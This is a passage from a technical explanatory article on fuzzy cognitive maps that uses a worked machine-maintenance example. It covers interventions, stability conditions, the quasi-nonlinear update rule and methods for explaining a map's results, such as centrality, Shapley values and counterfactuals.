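Doubling the workload doubles the failure risk. The manager could respond with more maintenance, which the modeller can represent in two ways. If the plant orders a fixed level of maintenance, the modeller clamps maintenance at 0.5, and wear no longer affects it. If the plant hires an extra crew, the modeller adds the crew as a new concept, held at 1, with an arrow of weight 0.278 to maintenance (the difference between 0.5 and 0.222). The regular crew still responds to wear and does less work because there is less wear, so maintenance rises only to 0.428 and failure risk falls less than it does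 with the fixed level.

The software by Mkhitaryan and colleagues handles interventions in the second way and lets the modeller scale them by effectiveness, so a programme that would reduce stress by 0.5 if fully effective reduces it by 0.1 if it is 20% effective. In their eight-concept example, an intervention with weights of -0.3 and 0.5 on the first two concepts lowered the first by 11.2% and raised the second by 10.0%. The other six moved by less than 2%. Very small differences may mean nothing, because the program stops once the values change by no more than 0.001 per step. In another scenario, one concept differs from its baseline by 0.000002, which could come entirely from stopping early.

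### Holding a value or only starting from it

A modeller can also change a concept's starting value and let the update rule set it from then on. Mkhitaryan and colleagues call this a single-shot intervention. In the machine example, it could represent one major service. Suppose workload stays clamped at 1, the map is at its fixed point, and the modeller raises maintenance to 0.5 for a single step. Failure risk drops to 0.200 two steps later and returns to 0.356 one step after that. It then overshoots to 0.410, because the crew did less while wear was low, and settles back at 0.356, so the service has no lasting effect.

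Doing the same with workload is even less informative. Without clamping, workload drops to 0 at once, and the other concepts soon follow. The same happens from any other starting state, so the map gives a failure risk of 0 for both an idle machine and an overloaded one.

Modellers usually pose a what-if question by setting the concepts' initial activation values to match the "if" part of the scenario, as Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2024) describe in *A revised cognitive mapping methodology for modeling and simulation*. To hold a concept with no incoming arrows at its starting value, they recommend giving it an arrow of weight 1 to itself. This works with the clipped linear function, but a standard sigmoid changes the value at every step. A workload that starts at 1 falls to 0.731, then 0.675, and ends at 0.659, and one that starts at 0 climbs to the same 0.659. To clamp a concept (hold its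 value fixed) under any activation function, the modeller has to override the update rule.

### Why so many runs end in the same state

Many maps, like the machine's, settle into the same state wherever they start. The sigmoid curve's slope is at most λ/4, so one step of the map can multiply the distance between two runs by at most λ/4 times the size of the weight matrix. If that product is below 1, any two runs get closer at every step and converge to the map's only fixed point.

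The usual measure of the matrix's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Boutalis and colleagues proved that a sigmoid map with λ = 1 has a unique fixed point if this norm is below 4. Harmati, Hatwágner and Kóczy (2021), in *Global stability of fuzzy cognitive maps*, discuss the general version, in which the norm must be below 4/λ. The machine's norm is the square root of 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.64 + 0.49, or 1.32, so the theorem applies for any λ up to 3.03. Because no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, every map with fewer than 16 arrows meets the condition at λ = 1, including many of the maps people draw by hand.

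Larger maps can fail the condition and still have a unique fixed point. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* tested this with 10,000 random maps of 2 to 20 concepts, each with between a tenth and all of the possible arrows. Each map ran from 100 random starting states for up to 50 steps. At λ = 1, each map ended in the same state in all 100 runs, both with the basic update rule and with the version that adds each concept's previous value. A map of 20 concepts with every possible arrow typically has a norm of about 11, which is far too large for the theorem to guarantee a unique fixed point.

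The review also examined a published map of European freshwater resources, with nine concepts and 17 arrows. It used the method of Concepción and colleagues to calculate the range of values each concept could reach. After five steps, every range was narrower than 0.0001, so all runs of this map also end in a single state.

Harmati and colleagues had already published a counterexample to the review's conjecture that any map will behave this way at λ = 1. Their map has two groups of four concepts, and each concept raises the others in its own group and lowers those in the other group. With weights of 1 and -1 and λ = 0.7, which is equivalent to weights of 0.7 and -0.7 with λ = 1, the concepts in whichever group gains a lead settle at 0.785 and the rest settle at 0.127. The map also has a balanced state with every concept at 0.426, but any small lead for one group moves the map away from it.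 Random weights rarely produce two such opposed groups, which is probably why none of the 10,000 maps behaved like this. But people may well draw such a map on purpose, for example to describe two rival parties or technologies.

Nápoles, Bello and Vanhoof described the opposite problem in *How to improve the convergence on sigmoid Fuzzy Cognitive Maps?*, writing that complex sigmoid maps often cycle or behave chaotically. By the theorem, this can happen only if the norm is at least 4/λ, which takes many strong arrows or a steep sigmoid.

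### Which guarantees hold

Anyone who relies on a stability theorem should check which one, because an early attempt to extend Boutalis's result to other slopes was wrong. The field accepted it for years, and Felix and colleagues repeated it in their 2017 review. The proof used the sigmoid's slope at one point when it needed the maximum slope. Harmati and colleagues refuted the extension with the map of two camps and with a seven-concept map that enters a two-step cycle.

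They also compared several valid and proposed conditions for a unique fixed point on a five-concept map. The table gives the largest λ that satisfies each condition. In their simulations, the fixed point lost its stability at a λ of about 3.67.

| Condition based on | Largest λ |
|---|---|
| Number of concepts (Knight and colleagues) | 0.66 |
| Number of concepts (4/N) | 0.80 |
| Frobenius norm | 1.35 |
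| Spectral norm | 1.89 |
| Spectral radius | 3.32 |

The spectral norm is the most that the matrix can stretch any list of values, and the spectral radius is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The spectral radius looks like the best choice, but it gives no guarantee in general. Take three concepts with these weights:

| From / to | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
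| Concept 1 | -0.5 | -0.25 | 0 |
| Concept 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Concept 3 | -0.5 | -0.25 | 0 |

All the eigenvalues are 0, so the condition implies a unique fixed point at any slope, but at λ = 40 the map has at least three. If concept 1 starts at 1 and the others at 0, the first two concepts end near 0. If only concept 2 starts at 1, both end near 1, and if every concept starts at 0, both end at 0.5. The proof assumes that shrinking some entries in a list of differences never increases the distance calculated from them, which is true of the ordinary distance measures but not of the special one used in the proof. A slope of 40 is unrealistic, but a modeller who wants certainty should use one of the two norms.

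### What a unique fixed point rules out

*A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* concludes that a unique fixed point makes a map useless for any simulation or prediction, and that modellers must avoid it "at all costs". This is right for questions put through starting values, because if every start leads to the same end state, comparing end states reveals nothing about the starts. For example, a classifier that receives each case as starting values would put every case in the same class.

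The objection doesn't reach questions put by clamping. The simulation varied only the starting values and never held a concept fixed. Clamping a concept changes the equations that the other concepts have to satisfy, so each clamped value can have a fixed point of its own. With a standard sigmoid, the machine's failure risk ends at 0.594 from every start if nothing holds the workload. With workload clamped, the result depends on the question:

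| Workload clamped at | Failure risk, clipped linear | Failure risk, sigmoid (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.580 |
| 0.5 | 0.178 | 0.594 |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.608 |

A unique fixed point is an advantage in a clamped map, because the answer then depends on the workload the manager asked about and not on the starting values the modeller entered for wear and maintenance. A second theorem by Boutalis and colleagues covers maps with input concepts, which act on others but have no causes in the map. If the inputs stay fixed and the remaining weights are small enough, each setting of the inputs has exactly one answer. Knight and colleagues wanted a unique fixed point for their map of industry in England's Humber region because they used it to rank 16 factors by importance, and several fixed points could have produced several rankings.

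A single-shot question does make sense if the map has more than one stable fixed point. Suppose the second camp dominates in Harmati and colleagues' eight-concept map, and the modeller clamps one member of the first camp at 1. The first camp gradually becomes dominant and stays dominant after the modeller removes the clamp, so a temporary push has had a permanent effect. A subsidy that helps a new technology overtake its rival could work like this. In the machine map, by contrast, the effect of any temporary push fades. To find out which kind of map they have, modellers can apply a push, remove it and see whether the map returns to its baseline.

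### Steeper slopes and reachable ranges

Modellers who need starting values to matter, for instance in a classifier, can try making the sigmoid steeper. In the review's simulation, raising λ from 1 towards 5 gave many of the larger, denser maps more than one possible ending. Under the basic rule, maps with fewer than ten concepts and up to half of the possible arrows were still at risk of having only one. A steeper sigmoid can never give the machine map a second fixed point, because in the map's only loop more wear leads to less wear, and such a loop has a single fixed point at any slope.

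A steeper slope also makes the map less precise. At λ = 1, incoming sums of 1 and 2 give activation values of 0.731 and 0.881. At λ = 5 they give 0.993 and almost exactly 1, so doubling the input barely changes the concept's value. The map begins to behave as if its concepts were either on or off. At steep slopes, adding each concept's previous value to the sum leaves fewer maps with a unique fixed point, but it pushes the values upwards.

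Switching to a different activation function can change the kind of answer a map gives. Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro ran a map of a food chain of grass, prey and predators, with every concept starting at 0.5. The map settled at a unique fixed point with a sigmoid but kept cycling with the hyperbolic tangent. They point out that the cycle may be closer to how a real food chain behaves.

A modeller can check for a problem before choosing a remedy by calculating the range each concept can reach, as the review did for the freshwater map. In *Estimating the Limit State Space of Quasi-Nonlinear Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, Concepción, Nápoles and colleagues (2025) applied this test to published maps of theft in a community, public health in a growing city and a car sales company. In all three, the upper and lower limits of the plotted concept met, which indicates a unique fixed point.

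If the limits meet for every concept, the fixed point is unique, but it may also be unique when they stay apart, because the calculation can combine extreme values that never occur together. On 1,000 artificial maps, the calculated limits were on average 0.05 from the most extreme values that the runs produced. When the calculation used only which concepts have arrows between them, without the weights, the average gap was 0.21.

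### Reading activation values as changes

The method that Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro propose in place of the standard one gives activation values a new meaning. People usually explain a weight in terms of change ("if wear rises, failure risk rises"), but the activation values in a classic map are levels. In the new method, they are changes too. An activation value of 0.2 for workload means that it has just risen by 0.2, and 0 means that it has stayed the same. A separate formula keeps track of the level:

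new level = old level + activation value × largest possible change

For each concept, the update rule multiplies each cause's change by its weight and adds the products, as usual. It then divides the sum by the total absolute weight of the incoming arrows and raises the absolute value of the result to a power β, keeping the original sign.

Suppose workload rises once by 0.2, with β = 1 and a largest possible change of 1 for every concept. Wear rises by 0.6 × 0.2 / 1.3 = 0.092, and maintenance and failure risk follow. Maintenance then pushes wear down a little, and the effects continue until all changes have died away. Failure risk ends 0.06 above its old level. If workload had risen by 0.4, it would have ended 0.12 above. The changes always end at 0, their unique fixed point, but the final levels depend on the initial change.

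The recommended arrow from workload to itself now repeats the rise of 0.2 at every step, so workload and failure risk both grow without limit, with failure risk eventually rising by 0.06 per step. A modeller who wants to represent a single, lasting increase has to leave that arrow out.

The division causes a more serious problem. If a concept has only one cause, the weight appears in both the sum and the divisor, so its size cancels out. Failure risk therefore changes by as much as wear does, whether the engineer gives the arrow a weight of 0.8 or 0.1. For such concepts, the model keeps only the sign of the expert's judgement, unless the modeller restores its strength through the largest possible change.

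The choice of β can also change the conclusion. In the public health map, the quantities kept growing with β = 0.8 but levelled off with β = 1.2. Nápoles and colleagues leave this choice to experts, who would need to know how sharply each concept responds to its causes.

They also suggest getting information from a unique fixed point by measuring how far a concept is from its final value at each step. In the original machine map, these distances for failure risk add up to 0.48 if workload starts at 1 and 0.24 if it starts at 0.5. Napoles Ruiz, Van Houdt and colleagues (2019), in *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, recommend counting the steps to convergence instead. This count is less informative for the machine, because the run reaches 0 at step 3 from either start.

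### The quasi-nonlinear rule

The remedy that *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* prefers is the quasi-nonlinear rule, which mixes each concept's computed value with its starting value:

A(t+1) = φ f(A(t)W) + (1 - φ) A(0)

The coefficient φ lies between 0 and 1. At φ = 1 the rule is the ordinary one, and at φ = 0 the map returns its starting values.

When φ is below 1, two different starting states can never lead to the same fixed point. The proof is short. At a fixed point A*, the rule becomes A* = φ f(A*W) + (1 - φ) A(0), which can be solved for the starting state:

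A(0) = (A* - φ f(A*W)) / (1 - φ)

Each fixed point is therefore reached from exactly one starting state. *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2023) gives this dependence on the starting state as the reason the rule allows what-if simulation.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a run settles. It also applies to the whole state, not to the one concept a manager cares about. For example, in an idle machine with φ = 0.8, starting maintenance at 0 or 1 leads to different final values for maintenance, but failure risk ends at 0 in both cases.

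For a machine that starts at full workload with everything else at 0, the rule does give an answer other than 0. At φ = 0.8, workload settles at 0.2, wear at 0.078 and failure risk at 0.050. But other values of φ give other answers:

| φ | Final workload | Final failure risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.030 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.015 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

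None of these is close to the 0.356 that comes from clamping. The engineer can't determine which φ to use from the machine itself, and failure risk doesn't consistently rise or fall as φ increases. For a classifier, the modeller can choose the φ that predicts best on held-back data. But in a map drawn by experts, φ is another assumption, and few experts could justify a particular value.

The rule also lets the result depend on starting values that the modeller never meant as part of the question. If failure risk starts at 1 instead of 0, its final value at φ = 0.8 rises from 0.050 to 0.250, although nothing that causes failure has changed. Even with workload clamped at 1, failure risk settles at 0.251 if the other concepts start at 0, and at 0.356 only if they start from their ordinary fixed point. Modellers who use this rule should therefore take every starting value from the baseline and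 change only the concept they are asking about.

Concepción and colleagues proved that the calculated range of reachable values narrows, or at best stays the same, as φ approaches 1. Low values of φ widen the range, but mostly by passing the input through to the output, so a wide range doesn't show that the map has captured how the concepts affect each other.

### Working backwards from a goal

Managers often start from the result they want, and inverse simulation looks for the inputs that would produce it. In the machine map with workload clamped, failure risk is 0.356 times workload, so a target of 0.2 requires a workload of 0.5625. Full workload with maintenance held at 0.5 meets the same target. The map gives no basis for choosing between these options because it doesn't include the cost of lost production or extra maintenance.

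For maps with many concepts, *Inverse simulation learning of Quasi-Nonlinear Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2025) uses a numerical optimiser to search for starting values that lead to the desired outputs. It uses the quasi-nonlinear rule because the search would be pointless with a unique fixed point, where either all starting values would lead to the target or none would. The method first calculates the range of values each concept can reach, so that the modeller can choose realistic targets.

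If the modeller specifies the whole final state, the formula from the proof gives the starting state without a search, but that state may be impossible. At φ = 0.8, for instance, workload always ends at a fifth of its starting value, so a final workload of 0.5 would require a start of 2.5. A search is useful when the modeller specifies only some of the final values, but it needs limits on what it may change. If the target is a failure risk of 0.2 at φ = 0.8, an optimiser could meet it exactly by starting failure risk itself at 1 and everything else at 0. That solution is useless because the plant can't set failure risk directly. The modeller should let the optimiser change only workload, maintenance and other things the plant controls.

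A counterfactual explanation is closely related to a what-if question. It gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered one particular result. *Backpropagation-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Quasi-Nonlinear Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* develops a method for finding this change.

### How to read the numbers

A manager can use the map to estimate how soon failure risk will rise only if somebody has defined how much time each step represents. Nápoles and colleagues propose asking experts how long each concept takes to affect the next. If the answer is an hour, 24 steps represent a day. Their method assumes the same delay for every arrow, which rarely fits. A crew may respond to wear within a week, while a heavy workload may take months to wear out a part. The position of a fixed point doesn't depend on these delays, but the path to it does, so the temporary rise to 0.410 after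 a major service may not appear in the real machine.

The size of a change is hardly more reliable. Mkhitaryan and colleagues report each intervention's effect as a percentage of the baseline, but that percentage can depend heavily on the choice of function. With the same weights, raising the workload from half to full increases failure risk under both functions, but by 100% with the clipped linear function and 2.4% with the sigmoid.

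Holding a concept at a fixed value can raise or lower it, depending on its baseline, so the direction of the answer can change too. With the clipped linear function at full workload, holding maintenance at 0.5 more than doubles it from its baseline of 0.222, and failure risk falls. With the sigmoid, the maintenance baseline is 0.568, so holding it at 0.5 reduces it, and failure risk rises slightly from 0.608 to 0.611. The modeller should therefore choose the clamped value relative to the baseline, placing it above the baseline to test the effect of more maintenance.

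We can test disagreement about the weights in the same way, by running the same what-if question on each expert's map. Going from half to full workload doubles failure risk in the maps of both engineers who disagree about dust. But at full workload, holding maintenance at 0.5 lowers failure risk from 0.356 to 0.200 in the first engineer's map and raises it from 0.738 to 0.760 in the map of the engineer who blames dust. The manager can expect a heavier workload to be riskier, but should find out which engineer is right about dust before paying for more maintenance.

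## How does a map explain a result?

Suppose the plant manager asks why failure risk is 0.356 at full workload. The engineer can point to the diagram, which shows that workload causes wear and wear raises failure risk. This answer is correct, but it doesn't explain why the value is 0.356, and researchers disagree about how much the diagram explains.

### The dispute over built-in interpretability

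In *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps: Their Role in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Apostolopoulos and Groumpos (2023) argue that the maps are explainable by nature because experts choose the concepts and links, and users can see and change every weight. They cite published applications, such as a map of what makes people accept a waste biorefinery in their area. Such examples show that modellers can let people inspect a map, but it is harder to show that a reader can work out why the map gave a particular answer. Apostolopoulos and Groumpos also concede that large maps are hard to interpret and that learning algorithms could turn maps into black boxes, models whose workings nobody can follow.

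Other researchers think the claim was too generous from the start. Hoitsma, Knoben and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Explanation Module for Fuzzy Cognitive Map-Based Reasoning Models*, call it a "rather naive assumption" that a map classifier is interpretable because its concepts and weights have clear meanings. Nápoles, Ranković and Salgueiro (2023), in *On the interpretability of fuzzy cognitive maps*, point out that a result depends on the starting values, weights, activation function and update rule together. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* also says that the activation function and update rule can make a map less interpretable. For the machine, the same four weights give a failure risk of 0.356 with the clipped linear function and 0.608 with the standard sigmoid, so the weights alone cannot explain either number.

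Part of the disagreement is about what "interpretable" means. *Prolog-based agnostic explanation module for structured pattern classification* (Nápoles, Hoitsma and colleagues, 2021) lists decomposability and simulatability among the components of interpretability. A model is decomposable if each part makes sense on its own, and simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation. Maps with well-chosen concepts are decomposable whatever their size, but they quickly stop being simulatable as they grow. The machine map needs four multiplications per step and about 11 steps to settle, which takes a few minutes with a pocket calculator. A map of 20 concepts with all 380 possible arrows needs 19,000 multiplications for 50 steps.

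Researchers have therefore developed several ways to explain a result. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the map actually computed. (Whether the map agrees with the real machine is a separate matter.)

| Explanation | Question it answers | Who might ask | Faithful to the computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | Which concepts have the strongest links? | A modeller checking a draft | No, it uses only the diagram |
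| Total causal effect | How strong is the best chain between two concepts? | An expert checking the structure | No, it uses only the diagram |
| Activation trace | How did the values develop? | An engineer checking a run | Yes |
| Shapley values | How much did each starting value contribute? | An analyst comparing inputs | Yes, relative to a chosen reference |
| Symbolic rules | What kind of case gets a different result? | A user who wants an answer in words | Only roughly |
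| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would have altered the result? | A manager, or a person affected by a decision | Yes, if rerunning the map confirms it |

### Centrality

The simplest measure of a concept's importance is its degree centrality, the sum of the absolute weights on all its arrows, incoming and outgoing:

| Concept | Incoming | Outgoing | Centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
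| Workload | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wear | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Maintenance | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Failure risk | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Wear ranks first, which is reasonable, since every influence in the map passes through it. But workload ranks last, even though it determines every other value at the fixed point. When workload is 0, all the others settle at 0. Centrality also ignores signs. If maintenance increased wear instead of reducing it, the table would be the same, but failure risk would rise from 0.356 to 0.738.

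Centrality is most useful while people are still building the map. A concept with a surprisingly high score may be two concepts under one name, and a concept with a very low score may be missing arrows.

### The strongest chain between two concepts

Kosko's 1986 paper also gave a way to measure how strongly one concept affects another through intermediate ones. The indirect effect along a path is the weight of its weakest link, and the total effect is the largest indirect effect over all paths. There is only one path from workload to failure risk that doesn't repeat a concept. Its links have weights 0.6 and 0.8, so the total effect is 0.6. The method only compares strengths, so it works even if the experts gave the weights as words like "weak" and "strong" instead of numbers.

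Finding the total effect by listing every path quickly becomes impractical as a map grows. In a map of 13 concepts with every possible arrow, there are about 108.5 million paths from any one concept to any other. *Advancing Explainable AI with Causal Analysis in Large-Scale Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Tyrovolas, Kallimanis and Stylios, 2024) avoids the list with an algorithm called TCEC-FCM. The algorithm removes all the arrows and puts them back one by one, strongest first, until a path appears between the two concepts. The last arrow added must be the weakest link of that path, because all the others went in earlier. No other path can have a stronger weakest link, or it would have appeared sooner. In the machine map, the algorithm first restores the 0.8 arrow from wear to failure risk, which leaves workload unconnected. It then restores the 0.6 arrow from workload to wear, which completes the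 path from workload to failure risk, so the total effect is 0.6.

The algorithm uses binary search because adding arrows one at a time would be slow in a large map. It restores the stronger half of the arrows and checks whether a path exists. If one does, it tries fewer arrows; if not, it tries more. Each check is a breadth-first search, which visits the concepts one arrow away from the start, then those two arrows away, and so on. A map of 1,000 concepts can have 999,000 arrows, but about 20 checks are enough for each starting concept. For n concepts and e arrows, the computing time grows at worst in proportion to n × e × log e, whereas the time needed to list paths grows like n factorial.

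The researchers compared three methods on random maps with every possible arrow, using 40 maps of each size. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Concepts | Listing every path | Adding arrows singly | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| 12 | 588 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| 13 | 6,822 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| 100 | too long | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | too long | 558 | 635 |

In dense maps like these, binary search is slightly slower than adding arrows one at a time, probably because a few strong arrows already connect most concepts. It is faster in sparser maps. Averaged over densities from 10% to 100%, binary search took 401 seconds for 1,000 concepts, compared with 630 seconds for the simpler method.

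Computer scientists have long known this task as the widest-path problem, and a small change to Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths solves it. One run, following the arrows backwards from a chosen concept, gives the total effect of every other concept on it. Tyrovolas and colleagues nevertheless describe their algorithm as the first efficient one for the task, and listing every path was a weak baseline for it.

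Negative weights cause a more serious problem. The paper illustrates the method with a map of four concepts, in which concept 4 affects concept 1 in two ways:

| Path | Weights | Weakest link by the formula | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 2 to 1 | -0.25, 0.68 | -0.25 | -0.170 |
| 4 to 3 to 1 | 0.36, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.054 |

The formula takes the larger of -0.25 and 0.15, so the total effect is 0.15, a positive influence, but the products add up to -0.116. If a modeller runs this map with the clipped linear function on a scale from -1 to 1 and holds concept 4 at 1, concept 1 settles at -0.127. An expert who relied on the total effect would get the direction wrong. A slightly more complicated rule that compares absolute strengths and works out each path's sign separately would avoid this error.

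### What the paths leave out

Even without a sign problem, the strength of a chain can differ from the effect the map computes. For workload and failure risk, there are three candidates:

| Measure | Effect of workload on failure risk |
|---|---|
| Weakest link | 0.600 |
| Product of the weights | 0.480 |
| Change at the fixed point, per unit of workload | 0.356 |

The product is the first effect to arrive. Failure risk reaches 0.48 at step 2 of the run in the first section, before maintenance has responded. After that, each trip round the loop between wear and maintenance multiplies the influence by 0.5 × -0.7 = -0.35. Adding up all the trips gives

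0.48 × (1 - 0.35 + 0.1225 - ...) = 0.48 / 1.35 = 0.356

Paths can thus explain the number exactly if they can go round the loop any number of times. This works for the machine because its values are never clipped. With a sigmoid, the effect of each arrow varies with the level of the concepts, so no single sum of products is right for every case.

The total effect ignores the loop. If the plant hired a better crew and the weight from maintenance to wear went from -0.7 to -1, the settled failure risk would fall to 0.32, but the weakest link between workload and failure risk, and therefore the total effect, would still be 0.6. An expert can use the total effect to check that a map contains a plausible chain from one concept to another, but a report to the manager shouldn't present it as the size of an effect.

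### Following a run step by step

An activation trace records the value of every concept at every step. With the weights, it also shows where each value came from. For wear at full workload, the trace gives:

| Step | From workload | From maintenance | Wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.600 | -0.210 | 0.390 |
| 5 | 0.600 | -0.1365 | 0.4635 |
| Settled | 0.600 | -0.156 | 0.444 |

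Multiplying the last row by 0.8 answers the manager's question. Failure risk is 0.356 because workload adds 0.480 and maintenance subtracts 0.124. An engineer can check every figure by hand, which makes the trace the most faithful explanation available.

We still have to decide how far back to trace the causes. The table treats maintenance as a separate cause, but the crew only works because there is wear, and there is only wear because of the workload. If we trace the causes back one more round, part of the -0.124 is also due to workload, and if we trace them back to the beginning, all of it is. Both accounts are accurate. A manager thinking of cutting the maintenance budget needs the one that treats maintenance separately, while a manager thinking of cutting production needs the one that traces everything back to workload.

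Traces are less helpful with a sigmoid. The machine's wear then settles at 0.550, but 0.5 of that is the sigmoid's output for zero input, and workload and maintenance together account for only the remaining 0.050. Traces of large maps are also too long to read, since running a 20-concept map for 50 steps produces 1,000 activation values.

In the master's thesis *Un Enfoque Dinámico de Explicabilidad para los Mapas Cognitivos Difusos*, Benito Gutiérrez (2025) condenses this information into a ranking of concepts. The method lists the causal paths to the output of a map classifier, follows the influence along each path over the steps of the run, and adds up each concept's direct and indirect influence. It explains one case at a time, so two patients with the same diagnosis can get different rankings.

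In the thesis, Benito Gutiérrez tests the method on data about dengue, COVID-19, diabetes and faults in underwater vehicles. Each test involves removing the variables that an explanation method ranks highest, retraining the classifier and measuring how much accuracy it loses. A larger loss counts in favour of the explanation. By this test, the new method beat both Shapley values and permutation importance, which shuffles one variable's values among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions become.

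Because the model is retrained, however, this test measures how much irreplaceable information a variable carries. A faithful explanation has to describe how the original map used the variable. In settled records of the machine, maintenance is always half of wear, so a model retrained without wear could predict failure risk just as well from maintenance. Wear would then seem unimportant, even though workload affects failure risk only through wear in the original map.

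### Dividing a result among the starting values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. If the team assembles one person at a time, a member's share is the change in winnings when that member joins, averaged over all possible joining orders. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, applies the same idea to a model's inputs.

Nápoles and colleagues adapt SHAP to fuzzy cognitive maps. The inputs are the concepts' starting values, and the outputs are the states the map passes through during the run. Suppose the machine starts at full workload just after a major service, with maintenance at 0.5 and the other concepts at 0. The reference is an idle machine with everything at 0. To explain failure risk at step 2, the analyst runs the map with every combination of the two starting values:

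| Starting values | Failure risk at step 2 |
|---|---|
| Both at 0 | 0 |
| Workload 1, maintenance 0 | 0.48 |
| Workload 0, maintenance 0.5 | 0 |
| Workload 1, maintenance 0.5 | 0.20 |

Workload adds 0.48 if it is included first and 0.20 if it is included second, so its share is the average, 0.34. Maintenance changes nothing if it is included first, because an idle machine has no wear to reduce, and subtracts 0.28 if it is included second, so its share is -0.14. The shares add up to the actual result of 0.20, as Shapley values always do.

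A Shapley value depends on its reference, so a report of the value is incomplete without it. The -0.14 includes the case of an idle machine, which may not matter to a manager whose machine is never idle. If the reference is instead the same machine at full workload with its ordinary maintenance of 0.222, the service lowers failure risk by 0.156 at step 2.

The method's main advantage is that it also works for maps that never settle or always settle in the same state. With workload clamped at 1, the machine always ends at a failure risk of 0.356, so the starting value of maintenance gets a share of exactly 0 in the final state. It does affect earlier states, which Nápoles and colleagues also use. But the shares can change sign between steps. Relative to ordinary maintenance at full workload, the service has a share of -0.156 at step 2, 0 at step 3 and +0.054 at step 4, when failure risk overshoots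 its usual level. An analyst who reports only one step could call the service helpful, irrelevant or harmful, depending on the step.

Shapley values also don't show the route an effect takes through the map. In the example, wear gets a share of 0 because its starting value is 0 and has no effect on failure risk at step 2. A reader could conclude that wear doesn't matter, even though workload and maintenance affect failure risk only by changing it. Shapley values are best read alongside the diagram, which shows the route but not the amounts.

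Computing SHAP values exactly takes a run for every combination of inputs, or more than a million runs for 20 concepts, so programs usually estimate them from a sample. Some combinations may also be impossible in practice. In their paper on total effects, Tyrovolas and colleagues warn that post-hoc methods such as SHAP, which explain a finished model, may wrongly assume that the inputs are independent. The concepts in a map usually affect one another. For instance, if the starting values come from settled records of the machine, SHAP would combine high wear with no maintenance, although the two never occur together in those records.

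Nápoles, Hoitsma and colleagues mention a broader objection from the literature that using Shapley values to measure importance causes mathematical problems, and that the proposed fixes create new ones. They also discuss LIME, another general method, which fits a simple model to the predictions for many slightly altered copies of one case. Because the alterations are random, two runs can explain the same prediction differently. *Explainability Analysis* applied LIME to map classifiers for COVID-19, dengue and energy prices.

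### Explanations in words

Many users would rather read that maintenance was too low than that its share was -0.14. Hoitsma and colleagues built a module for them in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. The module turns each of the classifier's predictions into a rule, with the inputs described in words and the predicted class as the conclusion. Prolog can search these rules in either direction, so a user can name a desired class and ask which inputs lead to it.

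In the first version, an expert had to hand-tune the curves that define "low" and "high". The 2021 successor finds the categories with a clustering algorithm, which groups similar values around a few centres, and also attaches a certainty to each word. Suppose the centres for workload are 0 (low), 0.5 (medium) and 1 (high), and the algorithm's fuzziness coefficient is 2. A workload of 0.5625 counts as "medium" with certainty 0.97, and one of 0.7 with certainty 0.66.

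Users question a chatbot by stating what they know, which inputs they are asking about, and which result they would have preferred. For example, the manager could ask what level of maintenance would have made failure risk acceptable instead of too high, given a high workload. If the records include a case with high workload, medium maintenance and acceptable risk, the answer is "medium".

Such an answer is easy to understand but only roughly faithful, because a word covers a range of values. Suppose the plant accepts a failure risk of up to 0.2. At a workload of 0.5625 the machine just meets this limit, but at 0.7 the failure risk is 0.249. Both workloads are "medium", so a medium workload is acceptable under one rule and unacceptable under another. The 2021 module gives each rule a confidence value, which is lower when similar cases have different results. A low value warns the user but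 doesn't show at what workload the risk becomes too high.

The module can also build its rules from the true classes in the data instead of the classifier's predictions. Its answers then describe the data and may have little to do with how the map works, so users need to know which version they are using.

*Backpropagation-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Quasi-Nonlinear Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* criticises the earlier rule-based approach to maps for producing explanations that are causally invalid and overly conservative. The machine example shows how an explanation could be overly conservative. At a workload of 0.85, failure risk is 0.302. If the limit were 0.28, cutting the workload to 0.7875 would be enough, but both workloads count as "high". Rules that can only move from one category to another would require a "medium" workload, which is a bigger cut than necessary.

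### The smallest change that would have made a difference

A counterfactual explanation avoids the categories and looks for exact numbers. Inverse simulation accepts any inputs that produce a desired result, while a counterfactual has to stay as close as possible to the actual case. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) states the problem as a search for two sets of inputs that lead to different outcomes and are close to each other by some measure of distance. A common way to solve it, which Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, is to minimise

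k × (new result - target)² + distance between the new inputs and the old ones

where a large k forces the result close to the target.

In the machine, lowering workload from 1 to 0.5625 reduces failure risk from 0.356 to 0.2. A program can find this workload from the gradient, which is the change in failure risk per unit of workload. The gradient has to include the loop. With the loop included, it is 0.356, and the required cut in workload is 0.156 / 0.356 = 0.4375. If the program stopped at step 2, before maintenance had responded, it would get a gradient of 0.48 and recommend a workload of 0.676, at which failure risk would settle at 0.240 instead of 0.2.

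CF-BP, the algorithm in *Backpropagation-Based Counterfactual Explanations*, computes such gradients exactly. Like backpropagation through time, it goes backwards through the map's steps, but it keeps the weights fixed and changes the starting values. It works with maps that use the quasi-nonlinear rule.

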